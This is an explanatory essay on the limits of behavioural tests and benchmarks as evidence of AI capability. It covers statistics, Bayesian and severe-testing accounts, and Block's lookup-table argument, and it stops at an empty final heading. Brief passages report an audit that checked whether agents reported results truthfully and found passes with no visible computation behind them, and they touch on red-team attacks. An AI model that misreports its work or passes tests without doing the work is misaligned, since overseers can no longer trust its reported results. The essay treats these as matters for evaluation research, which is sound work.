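# Why passing a single behavioural test is weak evidence of the underlying capability

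## What a behavioural test measures and what is inferred from it

A behavioural test scores only a system's outputs, not how the system produced them. Examples include multiple-choice exams, the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and nearly all the tests whose results AI companies publish with a new model. People usually care about the outputs as evidence of whether the system can do something, understands something, or is safe to use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 publications on the limits of such tests, describes a growing reliance on them for assurances about safety.

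Suppose a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) gets 90% on a set of school arithmetic problems such as GSM8K. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of which serve as the test. It is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. To score GSM8K, a program compares the model's final number with the answer key and ignores the working.

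Strictly, the score means that on one occasion the model's final numbers matched the key on 90% of these problems. Readers usually also conclude that the model normally gets about 90% on this test, that it can do school arithmetic, and that it reasons its way to the answers. The first inference goes from this run to what the system would usually do, the second from these items to the whole kind of task, and the third from the behaviour to the mechanism, meaning the internal process that produces the system's outputs. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I. The measurement M supports the inference I only together with some assumptions A, and inferences that go further beyond the measurement need more assumptions.

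Even the raw score depends on a correct answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected or removed faulty questions in fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems. Errors in the answer keys had hidden these failures, because one cannot tell from a score alone whether the model or the key was wrong.

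### From one run to the usual score

Most language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same model can therefore solve a problem once and miss it the next time. For this reason, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) defines a model's score on a question as its average over infinitely many repetitions, of which a single run is only one.

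*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which picks every word at random. It always has some chance of answering correctly, so one right answer shows little. Random guessing cannot produce 90% on 1,319 problems, but chance can still move the score. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its scores across runs scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), where n is the number of problems. That is 0.8 percentage points for 1,319 problems and 5.5 for 30. If the model instead always solves the same nine-tenths of the problems and always misses the rest, it scores 90% on every run, so a single score of 90% cannot distinguish the two cases.

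Scores often vary little between repeated runs of the same test. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-language models, reports three runs of each model on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The largest variation came on a test with only 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Scores vary more for agents, which carry out longer tasks in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares ten runs of each agent under identical settings and concludes that a gain of 3 points on a single run may be entirely due to chance. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where in theory the model always picks the most likely word.

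For a large arithmetic benchmark, the inference that the model usually succeeds is the safest of the three, and it is easy to check by running the test again. But repeating the test only shows how the model usually does under the same conditions. A model that gets 90% with one wording of the instructions may do noticeably worse with another.

### From these items to the whole kind of task

Repeat runs also use the same problems each time. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, the scores from three runs of one model had a standard deviation of less than half a point on every task measured. The paper warns against using that figure to compare models, because most of the uncertainty comes from which items are in the test. For a score of 90%, the usual 95% margin for item sampling is about 1.6 points either way with 1,319 problems and about 6 points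 with 100. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Those margins are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient: the test items are independent of the model (so nobody trained it on them), they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Nobody can test the second condition directly, and the items in a test of "school arithmetic" are unlikely to have been drawn at random from all such problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses an exam sat without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large ones. Yet the capability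 that matters to most users is a stable ability to do a whole kind of task, including cases not on the test.

One way to check what a test score shows is to write new test items. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka infer that an ImageNet score is better evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be right elsewhere.

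A similar experiment on school arithmetic has had a less settled outcome. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models using statistics that treat variants of one problem as related, and only 8 showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of those 8 models.

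More recent models still score lower when a problem's story changes. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the situations in GSM8K problems but kept the numbers and the answers. All 14 models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored roughly 2.6 to 6.8 points lower. Part of that drop may come from selection, because they had first discarded many rewrites that looked too easy. A drop of this size is consistent with a model that can do most school arithmetic, but not quite as well as its published score suggests.

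### From behaviour to mechanism

A benchmark scores answers, but it is usually meant to measure an underlying property, called a construct, that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues describe GSM8K as a task (short answers to word problems) and a metric (exact match) that together stand for the construct "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered at least some evidence of it.

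Inferring a capability from behaviour is hard because of underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with a sum. A user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57, which looks like addition. But if the user had first told it to output 57 whatever the question, the same correct answer would be no evidence of addition. In their other example, a man called Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may know about Ming vases, but he may also have memorised these particular ones with their labels, or be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

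Wrong answers can have several explanations too. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that such critics agree about the behaviour but do not locate its cause inside the model. Not all models behave this way either. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which used the same 100 school problems, only the small GPT-4o mini collapsed when given distracting text.

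Długosz and colleagues partly separated the causes by changing what they asked for. They reworded the worked examples in the prompt, or had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. Eight models had shown a significant drop, and in five of them it was no longer significant under any of the alternative prompts. The other three models differed from one another. Długosz and colleagues suggest several distinct weaknesses, including poor arithmetic and trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which thing, and they warn against blanket claims about whether language models reason.

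### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction into linguistics in 1965. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies dropping their toys. Ignorance of gravity or poor motor control could explain this equally well. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared at them for longer, as though surprised.

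Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid arguing over what it means for a machine to "know" something by distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to machines and concludes that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, nor does failing one rule it out.

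Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models use the distinction between test performance and underlying capability almost entirely to discount successes. They cite Hu and Frank's work on grammar. A model may choose badly when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, even though the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences often favour the correct one. The question also required the model to give a verdict about grammar, a skill that was not under study. Each requirement added to make a test stricter may screen out some undeserved passes, but it may also make a competent system fail for a reason unrelated to the capability being tested.

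### Two meanings of "capability"

Some disputes about test results persist because the two sides mean different things by "capability". One side means a disposition to succeed across a range of cases. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model can add if it would give correct sums when asked. Harding and Sharadin defend a careful version of this view, on which a model can do X if there are some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. They propose checking the aim by varying the question. The answer to 23 + 34 should change if 23 becomes 24, but should stay the same if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

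Others use the word for a particular kind of inner process, and ask whether the model really adds or only repeats sums it has seen before. Millière and Rathkopf hold that the process matters but need not be the one humans use. In their view, a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new ones, while a network with a general method would be, even if no human adds that way.

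Whether Kevin can detect forgeries depends on which of the two meanings is used. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin think it fair to say that he could. Someone who meant knowledge of what makes a vase Ming would disagree, and testing him on more vases could not resolve the disagreement. The dispositional meaning is enough for a shop that only needs correct sums, and fresh test items give direct evidence of capability in that sense. Outputs alone cannot distinguish between two processes that would give the same answers in every case, and Harding and Sharadin concede that their own check has this limit. The clearest usage is "capability" for the disposition and "mechanism" for the process.

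### Goodhart's law

A measure such as a test score also becomes less reliable once people aim at it, and this can happen in several ways. The observation is now called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about attempts to steer the economy through monetary targets, he remarked that a pattern observed in the statistics tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997, writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a parallel law, in versions that go back to 1969, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

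A test can be weak evidence even when nobody has trained the model for it. Its items are only a sample of the task, and more than one process can produce the right answers to them. The model may have picked up a rule that works on those items and fails on others.

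## How much one pass should raise confidence

A pass is good evidence of a capability only if systems without that capability would seldom pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after a pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

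The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a pass is if the system has the capability than if it doesn't. The false-pass rate is the probability that a system without the capability passes.

Suppose someone gives a new model a 20% chance of being able to do school arithmetic, and that a model would pass a test 90% of the time if it had the capability and 30% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so a pass changes the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the same figures for a medical test. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such models, 18 of the 20 with the capability pass, but so do 24 of the 80 without it, so only 18 of the 42 passes come from capable models.

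The table keeps the 20% starting point and the 90% pass rate for capable models, and changes only the false-pass rate.

| False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 96% | 2% |

Raising the rate at which capable models pass helps much less than lowering the false-pass rate. If capable models always passed and the false-pass rate stayed at 30%, a pass would raise confidence to 45% instead of 43%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the limiting case, in which a success that others can reproduce has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε when the procedure's false-positive rate is ε. A machine-checked proof of an open conjecture comes close to this limit. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has defended the Turing test by arguing that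 its false passes would be extremely rare.

### Why the false-pass rate is missing

Developers publish how often their own model passes, but almost nobody reports the false-pass rate, which is how often systems that lack the capability pass. Measuring it directly would require a set of systems known for certain, by some means other than the test, to lack the capability.

Kaur uses red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, to show why one of the two rates is useless without the other. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds has the same success rate on unsafe models, but its failure is no evidence. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five independent failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first attack.

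Researchers can at least estimate how well a very crude system would score. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a heavily compressed model that had respectable raw accuracy on three language benchmarks while giving the same answer to every question, because one answer was more common than the other. The paper therefore counts a capability as demonstrated only if the model clearly beats both chance and always giving the most common answer, including on a measure that gives each answer equal weight. This catches guessing and constant answers, but a more sophisticated shortcut could still pass.

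The false-pass rate is an average over the ways of lacking the capability, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose one in three incapable models has learned a shortcut that passes the test 90% of the time, and the rest never pass. The false-pass rate is 30%. If eight in nine have learned the shortcut, it is 80%, and if one in ninety has, it is 1%. These are the three rows of the table, and the test is the same in each. The questions alone aren't enough to work out a false-pass rate, because it also depends on which rival explanations are plausible for the systems taking the test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes this point about tests designed for people, which support conclusions about a construct only given plausible assumptions about how people produce their answers.

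*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a benchmark is invalid if any system without the target mechanism can pass it. A test with a 1% false-pass rate would fail that standard, even though passing it raises confidence from 20% to 96%. The standard suits someone who wants proof of a particular mechanism, but someone deciding how confident to be would lose a lot of useful evidence by applying it.

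### Adding a second test

If the model passes a second test with the same 90% and 30% rates, and the two tests are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. The odds become 1:4 × 3 × 3, or 9:4, which is a probability of about 69%. Independence here means that, both among models with the capability and among models without it, those that passed the first test are no more likely than the others to pass the second.

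Shortcuts break this condition. In the example above, every incapable model that passed the first test had learned the shortcut. If the shortcut works equally well on the second test, these models pass it 90% of the time, as often as capable ones do, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 43%. But if the shortcut works only 1% of the time on the second test, a second pass raises confidence to almost 99%. A good second test is therefore one where the most plausible shortcut fails, even if the test is no harder than the first. Results on real benchmarks are often correlated, so a second pass usually raises confidence less than simple multiplication implies.

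### Severe tests

The Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability, and people disagree widely about what a new AI system can probably do. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, offers an account of evidence that doesn't need a starting probability. On Mayo's view, passing a test supports a claim only if the result agrees with the claim and the claim would probably not have passed so well if it were false. The test's severity is the probability that a false claim would not have passed so well. It measures how thoroughly someone has probed the claim for error, not how probable the claim is.

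In Mayo's standard example, a hundred measurements of the temperature of a body of water average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true average is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, compared with 0.84 for "above 151" and 0.16 for "above 153". The same data can severely test a modest claim but barely test a bolder one. Similarly, a score of 90% on GSM8K severely tests the claim that a model does better than guessing, but not the claim that it can do every kind of school arithmetic.

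Severity and Bayesian probability can differ sharply. Suppose that only 1% of models have a capability, and that every kind of model without it has a 1% chance of passing the test. A pass then has a severity of 99%, which is the chance that a model without the capability would have failed. Bayes' rule, with the 90% pass rate for capable models, gives only a 48% probability that a model that passed has the capability, because false passes slightly outnumber true ones. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs this probability, while a benchmark's designers can report the severity without knowing how common the capability is.

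Mayo mainly objects to using likelihood ratios as tests in their own right, partly because they compare a claim with a single rival, which may be a poor one. One white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. Comparing "the model reasons" with "the model guesses at random" has the same fault, because it leaves out memorised answers and shortcuts. Mayo accepts that this is a problem for such tests and not for Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian can include every rival in the false-pass rate, but has to decide how likely each one is. Severity doesn't require those probabilities, but the test must be able to expose each serious way the claim could be wrong. In the running example, the average false-pass rate was 30%, but a model with the shortcut passed 90% of the time, so the severity against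 that model is only 10%, however rare the shortcut is.

The other objection concerns selection. Suppose a developer reruns a test until the model passes, then publishes every run. Most Bayesians count the failures against the model and hold that the plan to stop at the first pass makes no difference. Mayo thinks the plan matters because even an incapable model would eventually pass if it had any chance of passing each run, so the procedure was very unlikely to reveal that it lacked the capability. If the developer publishes only the pass, a Bayesian reader will also give it too much weight, unless they adjust the false-pass rate for the hidden attempts. An incapable model with an independent 30% chance of passing each attempt has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five.

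*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns Mayo's idea into a procedure. It takes the hypothesis that an algorithm predicts the intended construct, and proposes a test that the algorithm would probably fail if it were predicting something else.

### Luck and repeated trials

Luck is a separate problem from shortcuts, because a system may succeed once and have little chance of doing so again. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n successes in n independent trials is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% lower bound on the success rate:

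p = 0.05^(1/n)

The lower bound on the success rate is 5% after one success, 74% after ten out of ten, and 95% after 59 out of 59. Showing a success rate above 99% takes 299 successes without a failure. Kaur traces this kind of calculation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests, where success means producing nothing harmful. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts. That result cuts the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. It reduces the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only about 23%, which is very weak evidence.

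As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual formula for error bars gives a margin of zero when a model gets every question right, as if three correct answers out of three proved a 100% success rate. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian calculation that treats all success rates as equally likely at the start gives a 95% lower bound of 22% after one success and 76% after ten, a little less cautious than the formula above.

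Repeating a test cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, therefore calculates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions separately from accuracy on similar questions. The second estimate has wider error bars, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A single average can also hide where the variation comes from. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set their results varied less between attempts at the same question and more from question to question.

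Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both sources of uncertainty by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of a score as an estimate for new problems is

(σ² + w/R) / N

where σ² is how much the chance of success varies between problems, and w is the average run-to-run variance on a single problem. More runs reduce only w/R. On average the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so w was small, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bars by at most 23%. Adding problems would have helped more. Once Zhou and colleagues calculated the error bars correctly, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard. They used a low temperature, and repetition would probably matter more at a higher one.

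Many published error bars are too small because they are calculated as if related answers were independent. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out a correction, and *evalci* (2026) reports that the corrected standard errors can be more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Using another language model as the grader adds more noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeating the judgement at a temperature of 1 changed 13.6% of verdicts on average.

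### How often agents repeat a success

One coding agent in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A stronger agent had a narrower gap, solving 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation tasks, an agent made three attempts at each of 107 tasks. It solved 47 at least once and 14 every time. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and 1 every time.

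Newer models still seem to be inconsistent from run to run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released over about two years, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but all the models remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. How much this matters depends on the use. A programmer who checks each suggestion can benefit from an assistant that succeeds half the time, but when a company lets an agent issue refunds unattended, nobody is checking for mistakes.

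In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) checked each pass for four conditions: whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same verdict again, whether the answer came from work visible in the agent's record, whether the agent reported its results truthfully, and whether five further runs agreed with one another. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, 76 of 180 did (42.2%), and the most common problem was that results changed between runs. Even for Claude Fable 5.1, a recent model, 21 of 43 passes were on tasks with this problem.

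These figures show what fraction of passes held up, not how often incapable systems pass (the false-pass rate), and an agent that succeeds four times in five may well have the capability to some degree. The measure of stability is also noisy. In two rounds of reruns with the same model, results changed on 25% of tasks in one round and 46% in the other. But the audit does show that a repeatable pass can still be suspect. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had the most stable results of the five agents, but also the most passes with no traceable computation behind the answer (10 of 21, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5).

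## Identical answers from different internal processes

Even a system that passed every time, whatever anyone asked it, might lack the property the testers were looking for. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that could hold any conversation sensibly but had no intelligence. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people.

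### From passing a test to being able to answer anything

Block argues against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that to be intelligent is to behave, or be able to behave, in certain ways. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. This makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine had passed by accident. Block improves the definition in steps to avoid attacking an easy target.

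The first improvement is to define intelligence as a disposition to pass the test, which a machine that passed by luck would lack. But this definition still depends on human judges, who may fall for a few conversational tricks or mark down a thinking machine for its mechanical style. Block therefore removes the judge and defines intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He assumes that someone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, which is a large concession to behaviourists.

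That definition wrongly excludes intelligent people who aren't disposed to reply sensibly, such as someone who is paralysed or has decided to play dumb. Block's final version therefore replaces the disposition with a capacity, meaning that the system would reply sensibly if its internal conditions were right, for example if the person could move and wanted to answer. A capacity to respond sensibly to anything at all is far more than one test could establish. Block grants that his machine has this capacity, but argues that it still isn't enough for intelligence.

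### The machine that stores every conversation

The number of strings of sentences a person could type in an hour is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. They might keep the personality consistent by writing the replies an imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.

The machine is very simple. When the judge types sentence A, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for an hour.

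This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might say, so it meets the definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until one learns his method. In a footnote Block adds that an identical machine that came into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, would be just as stupid, because its processing would be just as elementary.

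Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the kind of information processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He doesn't require the processing to be like ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently. Denying that they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument excludes only one way of producing sensible replies. Block admits that he can't say much about what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, but he doesn't need a rival theory to give a counterexample. We could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

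If "capability" means a disposition to succeed, as Harding and Sharadin use the term, Block's machine has the capability to hold an hour's conversation. But in Block's view, it lacks the mechanism that people normally infer from such a conversation.

### Why the table is so large

Block considers the objection that nobody could build such a machine. He cites an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

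The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each extra sentence multiplies the number of entries. Multiplication tables, which *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives as an everyday example of a lookup table, grow exponentially with the number of digits. A table of every product of two one-digit numbers has 100 entries, a table for numbers of up to three digits has a million, and a table for numbers of up to ten digits has 10²⁰. The instructions for long multiplication fit on a page and work for numbers of any length.

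Block replied that the size doesn't matter. Behaviourists usually offered their view as an account of what the concept of intelligence means, and one logically possible counterexample refutes such an account. Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of the paper, suggested adding the condition that an intelligent system must avoid this exponential explosion. Block answered that this condition concerns what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adds it has already accepted psychologism.

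Block is therefore right about definitions. In practice, someone testing a real machine wants to know whether it could be working from a lookup table.

### Shieber's reply

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber agrees that Block's machine is logically possible and that some internal condition is needed. But he argues that a conversation can show that a machine meets this condition, if we accept a tiny chance of error and a weak assumption about physics.

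In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a prover's claim by setting random challenges. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines differ in structure, so that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, scrambles it, and asks which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the two differ, but has to guess if they have the same structure, because the scrambled copy then contains no clue. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round half the time, but has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20. The verifier can make the chance of error as small as she likes by adding rounds, although she never has a logical proof.

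Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test, with the judge's questions as the random challenges. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of questions, and the judge draws k sequences at random. By his formula, the probability that the machine nevertheless does well on more than three-quarters of them is less than

e^(−k/16)

For 100 sequences, that is about 1 in 500. For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but the formula gives about 1 in 10⁸. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the formula gives an upper limit and an exact calculation gives a probability below 1 in 10¹⁷.

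This lets the judge infer from a sample of questions how the machine would handle the whole space of possible questions, and so detect a lookup table. If the builders knew the judge's questions in advance, the machine could store the answers in very little memory. But a table that responds sensibly to half of all possible questions needs an entry for each question in that half, and the number of entries doubles with each extra bit of information in the questions.

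Shieber cites an estimate from physics that the universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits, or roughly 2³⁹⁹. Suppose each word of the judge's questions carries 10 bits, as it would if she chose among about a thousand equally likely words. Forty words then carry 400 bits, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forty-word sequences. Even if the table stored only one bit for each sequence, it would exceed the universe's capacity.

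Shieber's own calculation is more cautious. He rounds the capacity of the universe up to 10²⁰⁰ bits and assumes only 5 bits per word, based on Claude Shannon's measurements of English. The questioning must carry about 670 bits, which he puts at 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. The lower figure of 10¹²⁰ bits would require 80 words at the same rate. The estimate of the universe's capacity has little effect on the result because the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the storage. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would be enough.

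Block had suggested that the table might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits comes from the holographic principle, under which a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) uses similar reasoning to argue that the human mind cannot be a lookup table, since people can hold such conversations and no table large enough would fit in the observable universe.

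### What Shieber's argument requires

The judge must be free to ask about anything, and the machine's builders must not know what she will ask. If she keeps to topics they have prepared for, she learns nothing about how the machine handles other topics. Shieber therefore thinks a published transcript proves little to its readers, who cannot tell whether someone chose the questions to suit the machine. The judge must also know that the machine is not relaying another person's answers. Shieber gives a six-line program that could pass two simultaneous Turing tests by sending each judge's messages to the other, much as the man relays moves between the two grandmasters.

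Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but has not proved the Turing test sufficient for intelligence. He has ruled out one explanation of a pass, a table of stored replies. To conclude that whatever passes is intelligent, he also needs the premise that anything able to converse sensibly without such a table is intelligent, and he leaves open that some other argument might defeat that premise.

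In John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980), a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces fluent replies without understanding them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. If the argument works, a program's fluent replies would not show that it understands. Block's argument is narrower, because it allows that some programs could be intelligent and objects only to how one particular machine works.

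### Is the table really unintelligent?

Most people who hear Block's argument agree that his machine has no intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), thinks they agree too quickly, because they haven't considered where the table would come from. He estimates that the judge could send about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn, even with strict limits on what the judge may type. If a vast team of writers had written a reply to each, the machine would be relaying their thoughts after a delay, and it would not be a fair candidate for the test.

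McDermott therefore describes a way to produce the table automatically. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. An optimiser could calculate the program's reply to each possible first message and replace the general code with fixed instructions to print those replies. It could then do the same for each possible second message, and so on until the hour was up. The result would be a gigantic list of instructions equivalent to Block's table. Programmers already use milder versions of this technique to make software run faster. No step changes how the program behaves, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that nobody can dismiss the table as mindless without further argument.

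The argument assumes that a computer program could be intelligent, which Block accepts. The appeal to gradual steps is weaker, because a man can go bald without there being any particular hair whose loss made him bald. The optimiser also has to calculate the program's reply to every possible message in advance, so a defender of Block could say that any thinking took place during those calculations and that the finished table only replays it, as it would have replayed the writers' thoughts.

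The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but disagrees about why. He attributes the fault to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, and so thinks the example supports a form of behaviourism. Block's extension of the argument challenges this reply. An intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so a table could in principle control a robot that acted as a person would in every situation. A behaviourist would then have to find a fault in the robot's behaviour or call it intelligent.

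### A hidden germ or fluency in Italian

Shieber suggests that people who reject the Turing test see intelligence as something like a cold, which has a hidden cause. We can sensibly say that Peter isn't really ill and is only coughing to get out of school, because real illness requires a germ. People who accept the test, he suggests, see intelligence as more like fluency in Italian. After an hour of conversation in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that Pietro is only pretending to be fluent to win a scholarship, because being fluent is just being able to speak like that.

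An hour of conversation in Italian is only a sample. Someone who had memorised one side of a particular conversation would not be fluent, and a second conversation would soon reveal this. More conversation can therefore always correct a mistaken judgement about fluency. But if intelligence depends on a hidden internal feature, two systems might behave alike in every possible conversation even though only one has that feature.

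Dennett argued in 1985 that the test is strong enough because unrestricted conversation is much harder than people think. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he also rejects the charge that accepting the test is mere behaviourism. He writes that whatever thinking is, it should have effects that other people can observe, and that a good test turns unreliable judgements about it into clear results, much as the net on a basketball hoop shows whether the ball went in.

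Robert French's *Peeking Behind the Screen* uses an imaginary "Rock Test" to illustrate a test that is sufficient but not necessary. Anyone who can lift a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands is certified as strong. Failing shows nothing, since many strong people would fail. Even if someone passes, opponents of the test can object that there is more to strength than lifting rocks, or that the person may have found a clever trick. Dennett's confidence in the Turing test likewise depends on there being no easy trick for holding an open-ended conversation.

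### Compact rivals

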